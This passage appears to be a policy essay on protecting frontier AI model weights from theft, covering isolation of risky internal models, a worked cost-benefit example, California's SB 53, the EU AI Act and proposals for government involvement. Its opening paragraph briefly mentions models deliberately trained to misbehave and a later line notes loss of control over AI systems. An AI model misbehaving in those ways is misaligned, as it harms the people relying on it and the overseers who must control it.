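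Developers can reduce the burden of security by applying the strictest rules to only some models, which attacksurfaceai calls "differential security". A developer would list every model it uses internally, assess each one, and give those riskier than its best public model enough protection to stop a leading state-sponsored group (OC4). These could include models without safeguards, models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and versions adapted for hacking or biology. Many of these have few users, so isolating them would disrupt less work. The developer could learn from doing this before tightening security elsewhere.

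Anthropic already has a model that would be a candidate for strict isolation. Its August report describes an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company does not plan to release. Because the model serves no public customers, a strict limit on outgoing data would be more practical for it than for a chatbot. But it is also useful in research. According to thezvi, it found the root cause of 62.8% of a set of past problems at Anthropic, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Researchers will want to use such a model all day on code stored on ordinary networks. They can do that without reading its weights, but not under isolation as strict as the SL5 Standard's.

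Whether to adopt strict isolation is a harder choice for a developer in a race. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival state, a theft would wipe out that lead, and isolation would delay its work by two months. If the chance of theft without isolation is p, its expected lead is 6 × (1 − p) months. With isolation that stops every theft, its lead is four months. Isolation is therefore worthwhile only if p is above one third, and the threshold is higher if some thefts still succeed. These figures are invented, but they show why a company that puts the risk of theft at 10% might refuse measures that one expecting a 50% risk would accept.

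The calculation counts only the developer's lead. If the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in the developer's security spending. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little from the public's point of view. thezvi argues that sufficient security would address stolen weights and perhaps internal misuse, but not loss of control over AI systems or the concentration of power.

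Security rules also have to be tolerable for staff. If the best researchers leave for a less strict competitor, the secure company loses both people and knowledge, and the competitor's weights become the easier target. People also tend to work around rules that make their jobs impossible, and an unofficial copy of a checkpoint would undo a lot of expensive protection. attacksurfaceai suggests asking employees what they could accept and offering more flexible working where possible.

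The case for accepting the delay is fairly strong for a secret internal model, because the model is valuable to a thief and the company can contain the disruption. The case is weaker for a public chatbot, which the company cannot fully isolate and which open models may match within months.

### Legal duties in December 2026

California's SB 53, the main American law on this, has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. The law sets no minimum standard, such as SL3, so a developer could describe modest protection and still comply. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

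SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a state copied a model and studied it in secret, the developer would probably not have to report the theft, even if it knew about it.

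European rules are stricter, at least as written. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and to report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. The word "adequate" is open to wide interpretation, and the reports go to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public.

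### Whether governments should require, fund or help run the defences

Neuberger said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". attacksurfaceai saw no sign in 2026 that the US government would compel them. Anthropic has itself asked for binding rules. In June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that large developers should have to:

- run a security programme that covers weights, training systems, partners' access and insider threats, and describe it in general terms to the public and in detail to a government agency on request;
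- have testers attack these defences regularly, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and how far the repairs have got;
- report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it.

The third proposal would close the gap in SB 53, because a theft would count even if nobody got hurt. The first is vaguer. It would require security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but set no required level on RAND's scale or any other. The proposed civil penalties cover missing evaluations, missing safety frameworks and unreported incidents, but Anthropic does not list weak security as a violation. A company whose weak security made a theft easy could therefore avoid a penalty under that provision by reporting the theft on time.

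Supporters of a legal minimum can point out that voluntary commitments change. Anthropic issued several versions of its main safety policy in 2026 alone. thezvi expects the company to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, so he takes such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally". A rule that binds every American developer would also mean that none would fall behind the others by obeying it, though they could still lose ground to foreign developers.

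The argument against a detailed requirement is that nobody is sure what it should contain. RAND's experts disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5, and the chips for a complete SL5 enclave did not exist in March 2026. A law that listed specific measures now might force companies to spend heavily on the wrong ones. It would make more sense to start with measures experts agree on, such as tracking every copy of the weights, and to require tests of whether the rest work.

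Public money is harder to justify for companies this valuable, at least for their own buildings and guards. The newsletter attacksurfaceai still calls for financial as well as technical support from the US government. Public funding is easier to justify for research whose benefits would spread beyond one company, such as tools that automatically check a software supply chain. The newsletter also suggests that the companies and their wealthy shareholders could pay for some of this research and share the results.

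Governments also have classified threat assessments and specialist expertise that companies can't buy, and Rosen argues that developers would benefit from them. A former intelligence officer on OpenAI's staff knows how intelligence agencies work but can't share secrets learned there and doesn't see new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that some safeguards, such as high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for the company to achieve alone. The company had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time its models reached that stage. Misuse through the public service is a different problem from theft, but state-level actors are the opponent in both cases.

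Letting a government run the defences would go much further, but the US government's record gives reason for caution. CISA's testers spent five months inside a large federal agency's network without its security team noticing them. Government clearance rules would also exclude many of the foreign researchers the companies depend on.

Joint testing, in which government agencies run or help run test attacks on developers' defences, would be a smaller step. Anthropic supports trying this as the field matures. Testers with internal access could settle much of the December dispute over Anthropic's rating.
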